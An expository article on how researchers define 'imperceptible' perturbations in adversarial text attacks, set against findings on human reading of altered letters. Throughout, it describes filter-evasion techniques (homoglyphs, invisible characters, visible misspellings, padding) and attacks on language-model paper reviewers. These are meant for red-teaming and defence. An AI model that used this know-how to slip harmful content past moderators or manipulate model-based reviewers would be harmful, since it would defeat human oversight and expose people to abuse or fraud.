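# Defining imperceptibility for text attacks by what human readers notice

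## Text attacks, encoded characters and perturbation budgets

An adversarial text is text that someone writes or alters to make a language model produce a wrong or forbidden output. An attacker who alters a text starts with an ordinary one, such as a film review, an email or a question to a chatbot, and makes a small change called a *perturbation*. The attacker might swap two letters, replace a word with a synonym, or replace a Latin character with one from another alphabet. A spam filter that stopped the original message may let the altered one through, although a person would read the same advertisement in both.

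A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent to find the weak points before anyone else does. With adversarial texts, the team takes inputs that the model handles correctly, searches for perturbations that change the output, and reports how often the search succeeds. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source text attack library TextAttack, gives a typical result for a small neural network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The network misjudged 43 of 200 reviews before any attack. DeepWordBug, which makes typo-like changes to letters, flipped the verdict on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5 percent. It changed 15.5 percent of the words on average, or roughly three words in a review of about nineteen. These figures don't measure whether a moderator would have noticed the changes.

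Almost any attack would succeed if it could rewrite the whole text, so red teams set a *budget*, a limit on the perturbation. They usually say the change should be "imperceptible", so that a *reviewer*, a person who reads the text and could stop or report it, would miss it. The budget usually counts edits, words or tokens, and whether such a count tracks what reviewers notice is an empirical question.

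### Pixel limits and the lack of a counterpart in text

The demand for imperceptible changes comes from work on images. In 2013 researchers showed that a faint, carefully chosen pattern of noise could make an image classifier change its answer. In TextAttack's illustration the classifier takes a photograph of a pig for an airliner, and the two pictures look the same to the eye. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, write the altered input as $x' = x + \eta$, where $x$ is the original and $\eta$ the perturbation, and give a common limit on its size:

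$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, a pixel at 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, report that the field regards such norms as a good proxy for what people perceive in images. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, makes a similar point about sound, where attackers limit the distortion in decibels.

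Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because letters are discrete. Computers store letters as numbers, but the difference between two numbers doesn't measure how different the letters look. Latin a is 97 and b is 98, while the Cyrillic а, which most fonts draw just like the Latin one, is 1072. A limit of 10 on the change in the number would therefore allow replacing a with b, which any reader could see, but not with the Cyrillic а.

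Attackers have also tried to perturb the vectors that a network computes from words, since those are continuous. Zhang and colleagues point out that the new vector may not correspond to any word. They add that a small change to a text, such as deleting a "not", can reverse its meaning, whereas changing a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Morris concludes that there is no obvious limit to set for changes to text, and that researchers do not even agree on what "imperceptible" means.

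### From code points to glyphs and tokens

Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing systems, assigns every character an identifying number called a *code point*, written in hexadecimal after "U+". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of U+0061 for the letter a. The word "problem" consists of seven code points, from U+0070 for p to U+006D for m. A text file stores them as bytes, usually in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for each basic Latin letter, digit or punctuation mark and two to four for every other character.

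Software then processes the word in two separate ways. To display it, software looks up each code point in a font and draws a shape, the *glyph*. To prepare it for the model, a *tokenizer* splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole common words and otherwise pieces of words. Each token has an ID number that selects a row of numbers in a table. The model computes with those numbers and doesn't use the glyph.

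Replacing the Latin o in "problem" with the Cyrillic o (U+043E) leaves the word looking the same in most fonts. Such lookalikes are called *confusable characters*, or homoglyphs. The replacement lengthens the UTF-8 file from seven bytes to eight, because the single byte 6F becomes the pair D0 BE. A tokenizer with "problem" in its vocabulary no longer finds a match and has to build the word from fragments, perhaps "pr", the Cyrillic letter and "blem". According to TextAttack's page, two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same. This is true of stored strings, but different strings can look the same on a screen.

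Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, state that all tokenizers will split look-alike strings differently because the underlying bytes differ. This is slightly too strong, since some tokenizers clean up the text first. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on emojis and look-alike characters in text collections, describes two kinds of equivalence that Unicode recognises. Canonical equivalence holds between sequences that should always look and behave alike, such as é written as one code point or as an e followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence holds between characters that share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance or behaviour, such as a raised 2 and an ordinary 2. *Normalization* converts equivalent sequences to a single form.

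Models differ in how much of this cleaning they do. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen existing tokenizers. Ten apply no Unicode normalization, so their vocabularies may contain two é tokens that look the same. Two of the fourteen remove or convert *invisible characters*, code points that normally display nothing and take up no space, and the other twelve pass them on. No Unicode normalization form turns the Cyrillic о into the Latin o, because the standard counts them as different letters.

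The hidden difference can change a model's answers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers, and gave them forty easy questions such as "The capital of France is". When confusable characters replaced Latin ones, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percent of its original value, with drops ranging from 3 to 28 percent depending on the tokenizer. The researchers did not search for the most damaging replacements, as an attacker would, so these figures are weak evidence about the worst case. A perturbation can also cause errors without breaking a word into fragments. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" caused six of the fourteen models to answer incorrectly, even though each word has its own token.

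### Counting edits

The simplest budgets count changes to characters. *Levenshtein distance*, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965, is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

"Probelm" differs from "problem" by a *transposition*, a swap of two letters. The edit distance between them is 2, because "problem" can be turned into "probelm" by substituting both swapped letters, or by deleting the l and inserting it again after the e. One edit is not enough, since a single insertion or deletion would change the length of the word and a single substitution would fix only one of the two mismatched letters.

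For longer strings a program fills in a grid. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of one string and the first $j$ letters of the other, with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two current letters match and 1 if they do not. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. For "le" and "el" the entries $D(1,1)$, $D(1,2)$ and $D(2,1)$ all come to 1, and $D(2,2)$ comes to 2.

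The Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds a fourth option, $D(i-2,j-2)+1$, which applies when the last two letters of one string are those of the other in reverse order. In the example this gives $D(0,0)+1$, so "probelm" is at distance 1 from "problem". The addition reflects how people misspell. In 1964 Frederick Damerau reported that more than 80 percent of the spelling errors he examined came from a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of neighbouring letters. A red team with a budget of one edit can use "probelm" under Damerau–Levenshtein distance but not under Levenshtein distance.

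The unit matters too. The Cyrillic о costs one edit if the program compares code points and two if it compares bytes.

### Counting words and tokens, and scoring similarity

Other budgets use larger units. The *share of words changed* is the number of altered words divided by the total number of words, like the 15.5 percent in the DeepWordBug example. A cap of 15 percent allows 3 altered words in a 20-word text and 30 in a 200-word text. The table below applies three counts to single changes in "The problem is still open", with both distances measured in code points.

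| Change to "problem" | Levenshtein | Damerau–Levenshtein | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probelm" | 2 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| "problxm" | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Cyrillic о for Latin o | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| One invisible character inside the word | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| "issue" | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 |

The synonym takes by far the most edits of the five changes, although it is the only one that leaves an ordinary, correctly spelled sentence. All five alter the same number of words.

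A token budget limits the number of tokens an attacker may change or add. It suits attacks that only append a string to the user's request, because the share of original words changed is then zero. But a token has no fixed length. Altıntaş and colleagues measured between 1.14 and 4.40 tokens per English word across their fourteen tokenizers, so twenty added tokens could amount to seventeen words for one model and four or five for another. Altering a single letter can also turn one token into several.

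*Sentence-similarity thresholds* rely on a second neural network, the encoder, which turns the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$ into vectors. The score $S(x,x')$ is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The attack may use $x'$ only if $S(x,x') \ge \epsilon$, so a larger $\epsilon$ is a stricter limit, the reverse of the pixel case.

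The encoder can give a high score to a sentence whose meaning has changed. Morris changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", replacing two of the five words, and the score was still 0.93. He deliberately searched for antonyms that kept the score high, and found them less than half as often as perturbations that fooled the model under attack, so the threshold does filter out some changes. It is also less strict for longer texts, because replacing one word changes their score less.

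Published attacks use different combinations of these limits. According to Raina and Gales, TextFooler limits both a sentence-encoder distance and a distance between word vectors, BAE limits only the sentence-encoder distance, and IGA caps the share of words changed. Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest perturbation that fooled a model, once under TextFooler's rules and once under BAE's. The two rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation below 0.2 in every test. They attribute the mismatch to the different restrictions on which replacements each method may try. A red team can therefore infer little about whether a perturbation is small under one attack's rules from its size under another's.

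### Five meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers defend all these budgets with the same word, and it covers at least five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical display | Both versions look the same on screen | "problem" with a Cyrillic о |
| Unnoticed change | The reader is not aware of anything wrong | "The comittee met on Tuesday", when the reader passes over the missing m |
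| Unsuspicious text | The reader does not conclude that someone has tampered with it | "I'll be there in five mintues", which looks like haste |
| Legible text | The reader can still work out the intended words | "Fr33 m0ney, cl1ck here" |
| Preserved meaning | The reader would still give the text the same label | "a dull film" changed to "a boring film" |

The second condition concerns *noticing* and the third *suspicion*. The difference matters in practice because a reviewer may notice a typo introduced by an attack and do nothing about it. The fourth condition is *legibility*, and the fifth is called *validity* in tests where readers sort texts into classes. TextAttack divides attacks into those that preserve visual similarity and those that preserve meaning, which separates the fifth condition from the other four but does not distinguish among those four. Papers that formally define imperceptibility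 differ in which of the five conditions they use.

If an altered text looks identical to the original on screen, a reader who has only the screen to go by won't notice the change, suspect one, have trouble reading or get a different meaning. Otherwise, a text can easily meet some of these four conditions and fail others. Changing "The dose is not safe" to "The dose is now safe" reverses the meaning, but a reader who never saw the original can read it without trouble and has nothing to notice or suspect. "Fr33 m0ney" keeps its meaning, but readers can see that it has been altered.

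*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that assess scientific papers, gave people two tasks. In one, they had to tell which papers contained an attack, which measures suspicion. In the other, they knew that a paper contained an attack and had to find the paragraph, which measures how well a forewarned reader can search. The study adds that readers without a warning may well dismiss such changes as typos or quirks of style.

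### Hits and false alarms

A detection test needs both a *hit rate*, the share of altered texts that a reader calls altered, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of unaltered texts that the reader calls altered.

Suppose an experimenter mixes 20 altered texts with 80 unaltered ones and asks three readers to pick out the altered ones. Anna calls all 100 altered, which she could do without reading them, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 percent. Ben tosses a coin for each text and scores about 50 percent on both. Clara picks 12 of the altered texts and 4 of the unaltered ones, for a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Only Clara can tell the two kinds apart, but an experimenter who showed the readers only altered texts would have ranked Anna first.

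Guessing also helps in a search task, where someone who must pick one altered paragraph out of twenty will be right 5 percent of the time by chance.

A reader's hit rate depends on how readily she flags a text as well as on her eyesight. Clara could raise hers by flagging every text that seemed faintly odd, but she would also raise more false alarms, since ordinary writing is full of honest mistakes. If 10 messages in 10,000 carry an attack, Clara at her present rates catches 6 of them and flags about 500 innocent ones. A reviewer with that workload has good reason to start letting typos pass, which will lower her hit rate.

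## Which attacks have to go unnoticed, and by whom

Many text attacks do not have to go unnoticed by a human reader. Someone who posts abuse wants the target to read it but may not mind if the spelling looks odd, while someone who sends a fake invoice has good reason to avoid odd spelling. Researchers who require perturbations to be imperceptible often do not say which reader they have in mind, and their definitions suit different readers.

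### Three definitions

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studies changes to the way a text is encoded. It defines such a change as imperceptible if software that follows the display standards draws the altered text exactly like the original, or if the difference is too slight for the average reader to notice in common fonts. An invisible character inside "problem" meets the first condition, while a Cyrillic о that a font draws slightly wider than the Latin o meets only the second.

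Anyone can check the first condition by comparing two screenshots. Checking the second requires human readers, and the definition doesn't specify how many of them may notice or how long they may look. Boucher and colleagues allow the readers to be replaced by either a computer vision model that cannot tell pictures of the two texts apart or a limit on how much the pictures' pixels differ. The pixel limit can be badly misleading. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but usually a large one under the standard pixel norms. Similarly, a slightly wider letter at the start of a line shifts the rest of the line sideways.

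Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put a number on the reader's reaction. They list four constraints that an attack may have to respect: preserved meaning, correct grammar, overlap with the characters of the original, and *non-suspicion*, which means that the text must appear unmodified. To test non-suspicion, judges read a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and guess for each one whether it is real or computer-altered. An altered text $x'$ passes if

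$$\frac{\text{judges who call } x' \text{ computer-altered}}{\text{all judges who read } x'} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value is stricter. If $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and ten judges read the text, it passes when three of them call it altered and fails when four do.

Whether readers notice an attack depends on the setting as well as the words. Morris and colleagues give the example "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line but may raise suspicion because "gonna" is far too modern. They also note that a sentence could pass in a kindergartner's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper. So if a red team measures a value of $\epsilon$ with one group of judges on film reviews, that value may not hold for legal letters.

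Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, set two requirements. *Validity* again means that readers would give the altered text the same label as the original. *Naturalness* means that readers believe a person wrote the text. They argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing are ultimately meant for human readers, so getting past the software is not enough. They cite a fake news item that fooled a detector after an attack altered its proper nouns, changing one to "Donald Hobo". Readers would be unlikely to believe the story because no such person exists.

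Their participants suspected 60 percent of the altered texts but also 21 percent of the unaltered ones. A red team that chose $\epsilon = 0.1$ for the test above would therefore reject many unaltered texts.

In both tests, judges decide whether a text is real or human-written, or was altered by a computer. They can't answer that a person altered it to get past a filter, which a moderator would need to know. Someone who reads "suic1de" in a post will probably say, correctly, that a person wrote it, but may also see that the writer was trying to dodge a filter. If so, the post would count as natural and unsuspicious even though the reader noticed the alteration and understood its purpose.

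### The objection from real attackers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, think that most security research should drop the requirement that changes go unnoticed. They reason from what the attacker wants. Someone who sends abuse through an automatic filter wants the message to get past the filter and the target to understand it, and neither requires hiding the change. The target of "you foo1ish man" can see the digit and still understand the insult. A red team that allows only subtle changes leaves out the ones such a sender would make, and it may then declare a filter safe when people with no special skill can beat it.

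Chen and colleagues rank five goals accordingly. The first priorities are fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning, and limiting computation and queries to the model. The second priorities are small perturbations, measured by Levenshtein distance, and text quality, measured by fluency and grammar.

They also built a simple attack, ROCKET, from tricks they had found in real posts, practitioners' accounts and earlier papers. It makes crude changes to characters and adds irrelevant words. They ran ROCKET and five published attacks against BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained to classify texts. Three annotators per text then rated how well the harmful meaning had survived, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). The table shows some of the results for abusive posts. The success rates and edit counts come from a set of tweets with about 14 words each, and the ratings come from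 that set and a second one.

| Attack | Success rate | Average Levenshtein distance | Meaning preserved (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72% | 1,083 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85% | 19 | 1.03 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 56% | 9 | 1.45 |
| BERT-Attack | 57% | 22 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | 10% | 11 | 0.87 |

Any plausible edit budget would exclude ROCKET, which preserved the abuse almost perfectly but owes most of its edit distance to padding. A budget of 25 edits would admit BERT-Attack, which replaces words with others that a language model predicts as likely, and usually destroyed the insult. But DeepWordBug at its stronger setting fooled the model more often than ROCKET did, with about 19 edits, though it lost some of the meaning. The results therefore support the claim that an edit budget excludes a practical attack, but they don't show that attackers gain nothing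 by making small changes.

Chen and colleagues concede that quality sometimes matters, since spam and fake news are more likely to get the response the attacker wants if they are fluent and look natural. Their ranking is meant for situations where the attacker's goals conflict. Their evidence is also weakest for these kinds of text. ROCKET fooled the model on only 1.1 and 6.5 percent of messages in two spam collections, and on 7.2 and 4.4 percent in two collections of unreliable or satirical news. The published attacks mostly did no better. All the attacks targeted one older model, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's filters, but the argument about what a sender of abuse wants does not depend on them.

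### How ordinary users alter their words

People who post online visibly alter words. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe a database of more than two million distinct spellings from online texts, including correct ones, and give two main reasons for the altered ones. Some writers want to avoid moderation, as with "suic1de". Others want emphasis, as with "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans", which works only if readers notice the change. Altered spellings also tend to accompany hostile opinions. In November 2021, 67 percent of the tweets found by searching for "democrats" were negative, compared with 87 percent when the search included altered spellings.

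In an earlier paper, *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues from the same group compared such spellings with the output of attack software. They extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, many of them from collections of abusive posts, and named the collection ANTHRO. Writers had inserted hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), repeated letters ("diiirty") and swapped in letters with the same sound ("republikan"). The researchers then listed the variants of offensive words that were in ANTHRO or that three published attacks could produce, and searched for them in real comments. On Reddit they searched for variants of five words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it. In 34 million comments on news sites they searched for variants of more than 3,000 words and counted any that appeared.

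| Source of the variants | Main kind of change | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Accents added to letters | 1 of 31 | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | Look-alike characters | 0 of 31 | 0.27% |
| TextBugger | Typos, swaps and visible symbols | 126 of 244 | 7.1% |
| ANTHRO | Spellings from real posts | 266 of 323 | 55.7% |

Commenters hardly ever used the accents and look-alike characters that VIPER and DeepWordBug rely on. This is the best available evidence that real alterations are mostly visible, but it is limited. The percentages measure the share of possible variants that turned up at least once, not the share of all alterations that readers could see. The sources are also full of abuse, whose writers want people to read it, while a fraudster has more reason to hide a change. In addition, none of the three published attacks in the comparison uses invisible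 characters.

Visible alterations can be enough to weaken a filter. When Le and colleagues replaced half the words in each text with altered spellings from their collection, the precision of Perspective, Google's toxic-comment detector, fell from 0.95 to 0.82. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) also report that automated moderation can miss content that people readily recognise as harmful.

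Readers also judge an odd spelling by what they have seen elsewhere. Le and colleagues showed people an original sentence with two altered versions, one by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger, and asked which version a human was more likely to have written. Crowd workers and professional annotators both chose ANTHRO about 70 percent of the time. Some said its spellings looked like genuine typos, and others said they had seen such spellings on Reddit or YouTube. Because these readers could compare both versions with the original, their choices show which alteration seemed more human, but not which one they would have missed.

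### Who reads the altered text

Whether Chen and colleagues are right depends on whom the attacker has to get past. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks in a similar way. Their categories range from attacks where the attacker receives a fixed starting point and may make only changes that no person can detect, to attacks where he may submit anything. In between, he may have to preserve the content of a given original, deliver a payload of his own, or produce something that looks real. The person who perceives the result may be on the attacker's side, a neutral third party, or a guard.

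For text, four situations cover most of the ground. The last column uses the five meanings of "imperceptible" from the earlier table.

| Who reads the text | Example | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| No person | A program sorts messages and nobody checks them | None of the five |
| A recipient who only has to understand it | Abuse, or a pirated book | Legible text and preserved meaning |
| A recipient who is the victim | A phishing email | Unsuspicious, legible text and preserved meaning |
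| A reviewer who guards the channel | A paper altered to raise its score from a language model | Unsuspicious text at least, and preferably an unnoticed change |

If no person reads the text, the attacker can submit gibberish as long as it produces the desired output. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition, since nobody is watching what he holds up to the camera. Dyrmishi and colleagues also accept this exception, calling for human evaluation unless the target system neither involves nor affects people. In practice the exception may be narrower, because a person may still review the text later, such as an engineer who reads the logs after a week and blocks the sender. An attacker who expects this has a reason to be subtle, because he can then use the attack for longer.

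The objection succeeds where the recipient only has to understand the message. Gilmer and colleagues describe viewers of a pirated boxing match who tolerate a cropped picture because they want to see the fight. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about readers of an illegally copied PDF, who know that someone has altered it and do not care. Unlike these viewers and readers, the target of abuse is not complicit, but odd spelling still does not protect her, because the harm is done once she understands the words. Dyrmishi and colleagues include hate speech among the texts that should look natural. Their validity requirement suits hate speech, which has failed if nobody finds it hateful, but their naturalness requirement does not.

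One of the two dangers that Boucher and colleagues use to motivate their work is text that people can read easily but machines cannot, which would let bad actors evade content filters. The characters they study would serve that purpose, but so would a visible change such as "fr33 m0ney", provided that the filter fails on it.

An attack that has to deceive its victim must meet stricter requirements. She may notice a typo in an email and still pay the invoice, so the attack can succeed if she notices the change, but not if she becomes suspicious. She also has to understand the request, so the perturbation can't turn "pay by Friday" into nonsense. Naturalness, in the sense used by Dyrmishi and colleagues, comes close to these requirements, and the concession Chen and colleagues make about spam and fake news applies here. Boucher and colleagues mention that in 2018 the developers of SpamAssassin,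 an open-source spam filter, discussed how to handle invisible characters found in sextortion scams, which threaten to publish intimate material about the recipient. These characters don't change the threat the victim sees on her screen.

A reviewer who screens the channel can stop an attack because she notices the alteration itself. A budget meant to keep changes below a reviewer's notice makes sense only when there is such a reviewer. Even then, hiding the change helps only if she would otherwise approve the text. A moderator who finds a threat in an altered post will remove it for the threat, however well the Cyrillic letters are hidden. To get past her, an attacker needs a text that looks harmless and still changes the model's output.

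The altered scientific papers in *Breaking the Reviewer* fit this description. A human referee who reads such a paper may have no complaint about its content, in which case odd wording or spelling is the main thing that could expose the author. If the referee instead pastes the paper into a language model and copies its verdict, no person reads the paper and the author doesn't need to hide the changes.

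The other danger Boucher and colleagues describe also involves moderators, but their definition fits it poorly. They imagine a government inciting violence against a minority in a language that a social media company's staff cannot read. Perturbations could spoil both the machine translation and the toxicity filter the moderators rely on. A moderator who does not know the language would probably also miss an ordinary misspelling, so the only person who could stop the attack might not notice a change that is obvious to the average reader.

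Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an altered input nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. Subtle changes often helped, but an attacker who couldn't make them could usually make a larger change or start from a different input. In one of their examples, guards watch an entrance where cameras search for banned faces. Any disguise will get an intruder past the guards if the result looks like a real person with an uncovered face, because the guards don't know what the intruder looked like before.

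Most reviewers of text are in the same position as those guards, because they can react only to the text in front of them. A moderator who reads "The issue is still open" cannot know that it once said "problem", even though the change took six character edits. "The problxm is still open" is only one edit from the original, but it contains an obvious mistake. A reviewer who also has the original, such as a lawyer checking a returned contract against her own draft, can see how much the text has changed and may notice even a flawless synonym.

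Gilmer and colleagues note that what an observer can distinguish also depends on how much time she has and whether she is motivated to look for differences. A moderator who gives each post ten seconds and a referee who spends an afternoon on a paper would therefore require different limits, even if both were equally good at spotting errors.

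## How transposed and replaced letters slow readers down

In September 2003, a paragraph beginning "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" spread across the internet. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. If that were true, an attacker could scramble the inner letters of every word and a reviewer would still read the text easily.

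Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of nobody in the city studying how people read words with scrambled letters. The closest work was a 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham by Graham Rawlinson, who later wrote that randomising the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. Davis tried scrambling the middle letters of words in sentences from BBC news. "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs" takes some effort to read, and "magltheuansr" (manslaughter) takes more. Readers also can't tell whether "slat" is the original word or a scrambled "salt".

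The message was easy to read for reasons not given in it. In the sentence claiming that the rest of the word can be a total mess, 8 of the 15 words are intact, because scrambling the middle letters can't change a word of three letters or fewer. These short words, such as "the" and "and", make the grammar clear. Most of the scrambled words only swap neighbouring letters, as in "porbelm". No scrambled word turns into another word, and spellings such as "toatl" still suggest the right sound.

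### What a swap costs

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much transposed letters slow reading. They asked 30 students at Durham to read 80 sentences with two letters swapped in every content word longer than four letters, about 40 percent of all words. An eye tracker recorded each fixation, a pause of the eyes on one spot, and each regression, a jump back to earlier text.

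| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Regressions | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | "solve the problem" | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% | 236 ms |
| Inside the word | "slove the probelm" | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% | 244 ms |
| End | "sloev the problme" | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% | 246 ms |
| Beginning | "oslve the rpoblem" | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% | 259 ms |

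Reading speed fell by 11 percent for swaps inside the word, 26 percent for swaps at the end and 36 percent for swaps at the beginning. (The accepted manuscript prints 12 percent for the first figure, but a drop from 255 to 227 is 11 percent.) The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said there were a few words they had not understood.

A second experiment closely matches the figure for swaps inside the word, a drop from 255 to 227 words a minute, which amounts to 12 percent more reading time. In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) used seven-word French sentences and swapped neighbouring consonants in three of the words, leaving the first two and last two letters in place. Average reading time rose from 1,875 to 2,107 milliseconds, also 12 percent. The two experiments altered nearly the same share of words.

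### Swapped letters against replaced letters

Rayner and colleagues compare their results with a 1975 experiment in which Keith Rayner and J. S. Kaiser replaced letters instead of swapping them. When the new letters had a similar shape, reading time doubled for changes inside the word ("pncblem") or at the end ("problnc") and rose to 2.5 times normal for changes at the beginning ("qroblem"). With dissimilar letters, reading time tripled for changes inside the word ("prkylem") or at the end ("problky") and quadrupled for changes at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension was worse in every case except when letters inside the word were replaced with similar ones.

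Replaced letters seem to slow readers far more than swapped ones, but the comparison depends on how much of the text each experiment altered. The swaps affected about 40 percent of the words. Rayner and colleagues do not say what share of words had replaced letters in the 1975 texts. If every word did, that would explain part of the difference.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. At 255 words a minute, a word takes 235 milliseconds on average, and at 227 it takes 264. If the altered words caused all of the extra 29 milliseconds, each one added 29 / 0.4, or about 73, milliseconds. A text with such a swap in every word would then take about 308 milliseconds a word to read, or 1.3 times the normal time. The table applies the same calculation to the other positions and gives all reading times as multiples of normal.

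| Position | Swaps in 40% of words, measured | Swaps in every word, estimated | Similar letters replaced, 1975 | Dissimilar letters replaced, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| End | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Beginning | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4 |

By this estimate, swapping letters inside a word slows readers much less than replacing one there. At the start or end of a word, though, a swap could slow them nearly as much as replacing a letter with a similar one. The estimate assumes that alterations slow the reading of short words as much as long ones and that correct neighbouring words don't help readers with the altered ones, so it could be too high or too low. Even so, it shows that the published figures can't be treated as a fixed ratio between the effects of swaps and replacements.

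Experiments give a fairer comparison when they swap two letters in one version of a word and replace the same two letters in another. Man, Parker and Taylor (2024), in *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, showed 54 native Chinese speakers English sentences that contained "cheaply", "chepaly" or "chegely". The readers spent longer on the swapped version than on the correct word, and longer still on the version with replaced letters, although both altered versions are at Levenshtein distance 2 from "cheaply".

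The effect of letter shape is less certain. In an experiment in *One more trip to Barcetona*, a paper on misspelled city names and common words, participants saw a string for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it was a word. They rejected misspelled common words in 691 milliseconds when the wrong letter resembled the right one and in 699 when it did not, but the difference was not reliable. The 1975 readers instead had to work out which word the writer meant, and a similar letter shape may help with that even if it makes no difference to noticing a misspelling.

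### Letter identity and letter position

That experiment used a test called *lexical decision*, which also shows that swapped letters are harder to notice than replaced ones. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, ran the test on simulated road signs. Sixty-eight French speakers watched a motorway from a driver's point of view and pressed one of two keys to say whether each approaching sign showed a real word. Some signs showed a word with two neighbouring inner letters swapped, like "gadren" for "garden", and others showed one with the same two letters replaced, like "gatsen". Participants accepted 11 to 16 percent of the swapped strings as words, but only 1 to 2 percent of the strings with replaced letters. They also took 68 to 96 milliseconds longer to reject a swapped string than one with replaced letters.

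Masked priming gives the same result without asking anyone to judge a misspelling. The experimenter flashes a string, the prime, for about 50 milliseconds, masks it so that the participant doesn't see it, and then shows a real word. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (Lee, Pagán and colleagues, 2024) reports that people recognise "judge" faster after "jugde" than after "junpe". *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that "jugde" also speeds up responses to "court". The swapped string must therefore have activated the meaning of "judge" as well as its spelling.

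Psychologists conclude that readers register a word's letters more firmly than their order, but disagree about the mechanism. In one family of models, each letter's position is uncertain, so a reader may register the fourth letter as the third or fifth. Another family represents a word by its *open bigrams*, all its pairs of letters in the order they appear, adjacent or not. "Table" has ten: TA, TB, TL, TE, AB, AL, AE, BL, BE and LE. "Talbe" keeps nine of them, since only BL becomes LB. "Tarpe", which replaces the same two letters, keeps only TA, TE and AE.

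This count alone can't explain why the position of a swap matters so much, because "atble" also keeps nine of the ten pairs. Some bigram models therefore give extra weight to the letters at the edges of a word.

### What makes a swap expensive

Other experiments confirm that swaps at the edges of a word disrupt reading most. Lee and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Sarah White and colleagues, in which "rpoblem" and "problme" disrupted readers more than "porblem" or "probelm". One reason is crowding, which makes a letter harder to recognise when others are close by. The first and last letters are less crowded because each has a space on one side. Rebecca Johnson and Morgan Eisler tested this explanation by filling the spaces between words with # signs, as Warrington and colleagues report. The last letter then no longer mattered more than the inner letters, but the first letter still did. Crowding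 therefore seems to explain the effect at the end of a word, while the beginning matters for some further reason, perhaps because the first letters narrow down which words are possible.

Words are also harder to read when the swapped letters are further apart. Readers find "porbelm", which swaps only neighbouring letters, easier than "pborlem", and Man and colleagues cite eye-tracking evidence that fixations lengthen with this distance. Fixations are also longer when a vowel is swapped with a consonant than when two letters of the same kind are swapped. Pagan, Blythe and Liversedge (2020) compared swaps among the first three letters of a word in children and adults. Swapping the first and third letters caused the most disruption, and swapping the second and third caused the least. Swapping the first and third covers a greater distance and also moves the first letter, so the comparison doesn't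 show how much each contributed.

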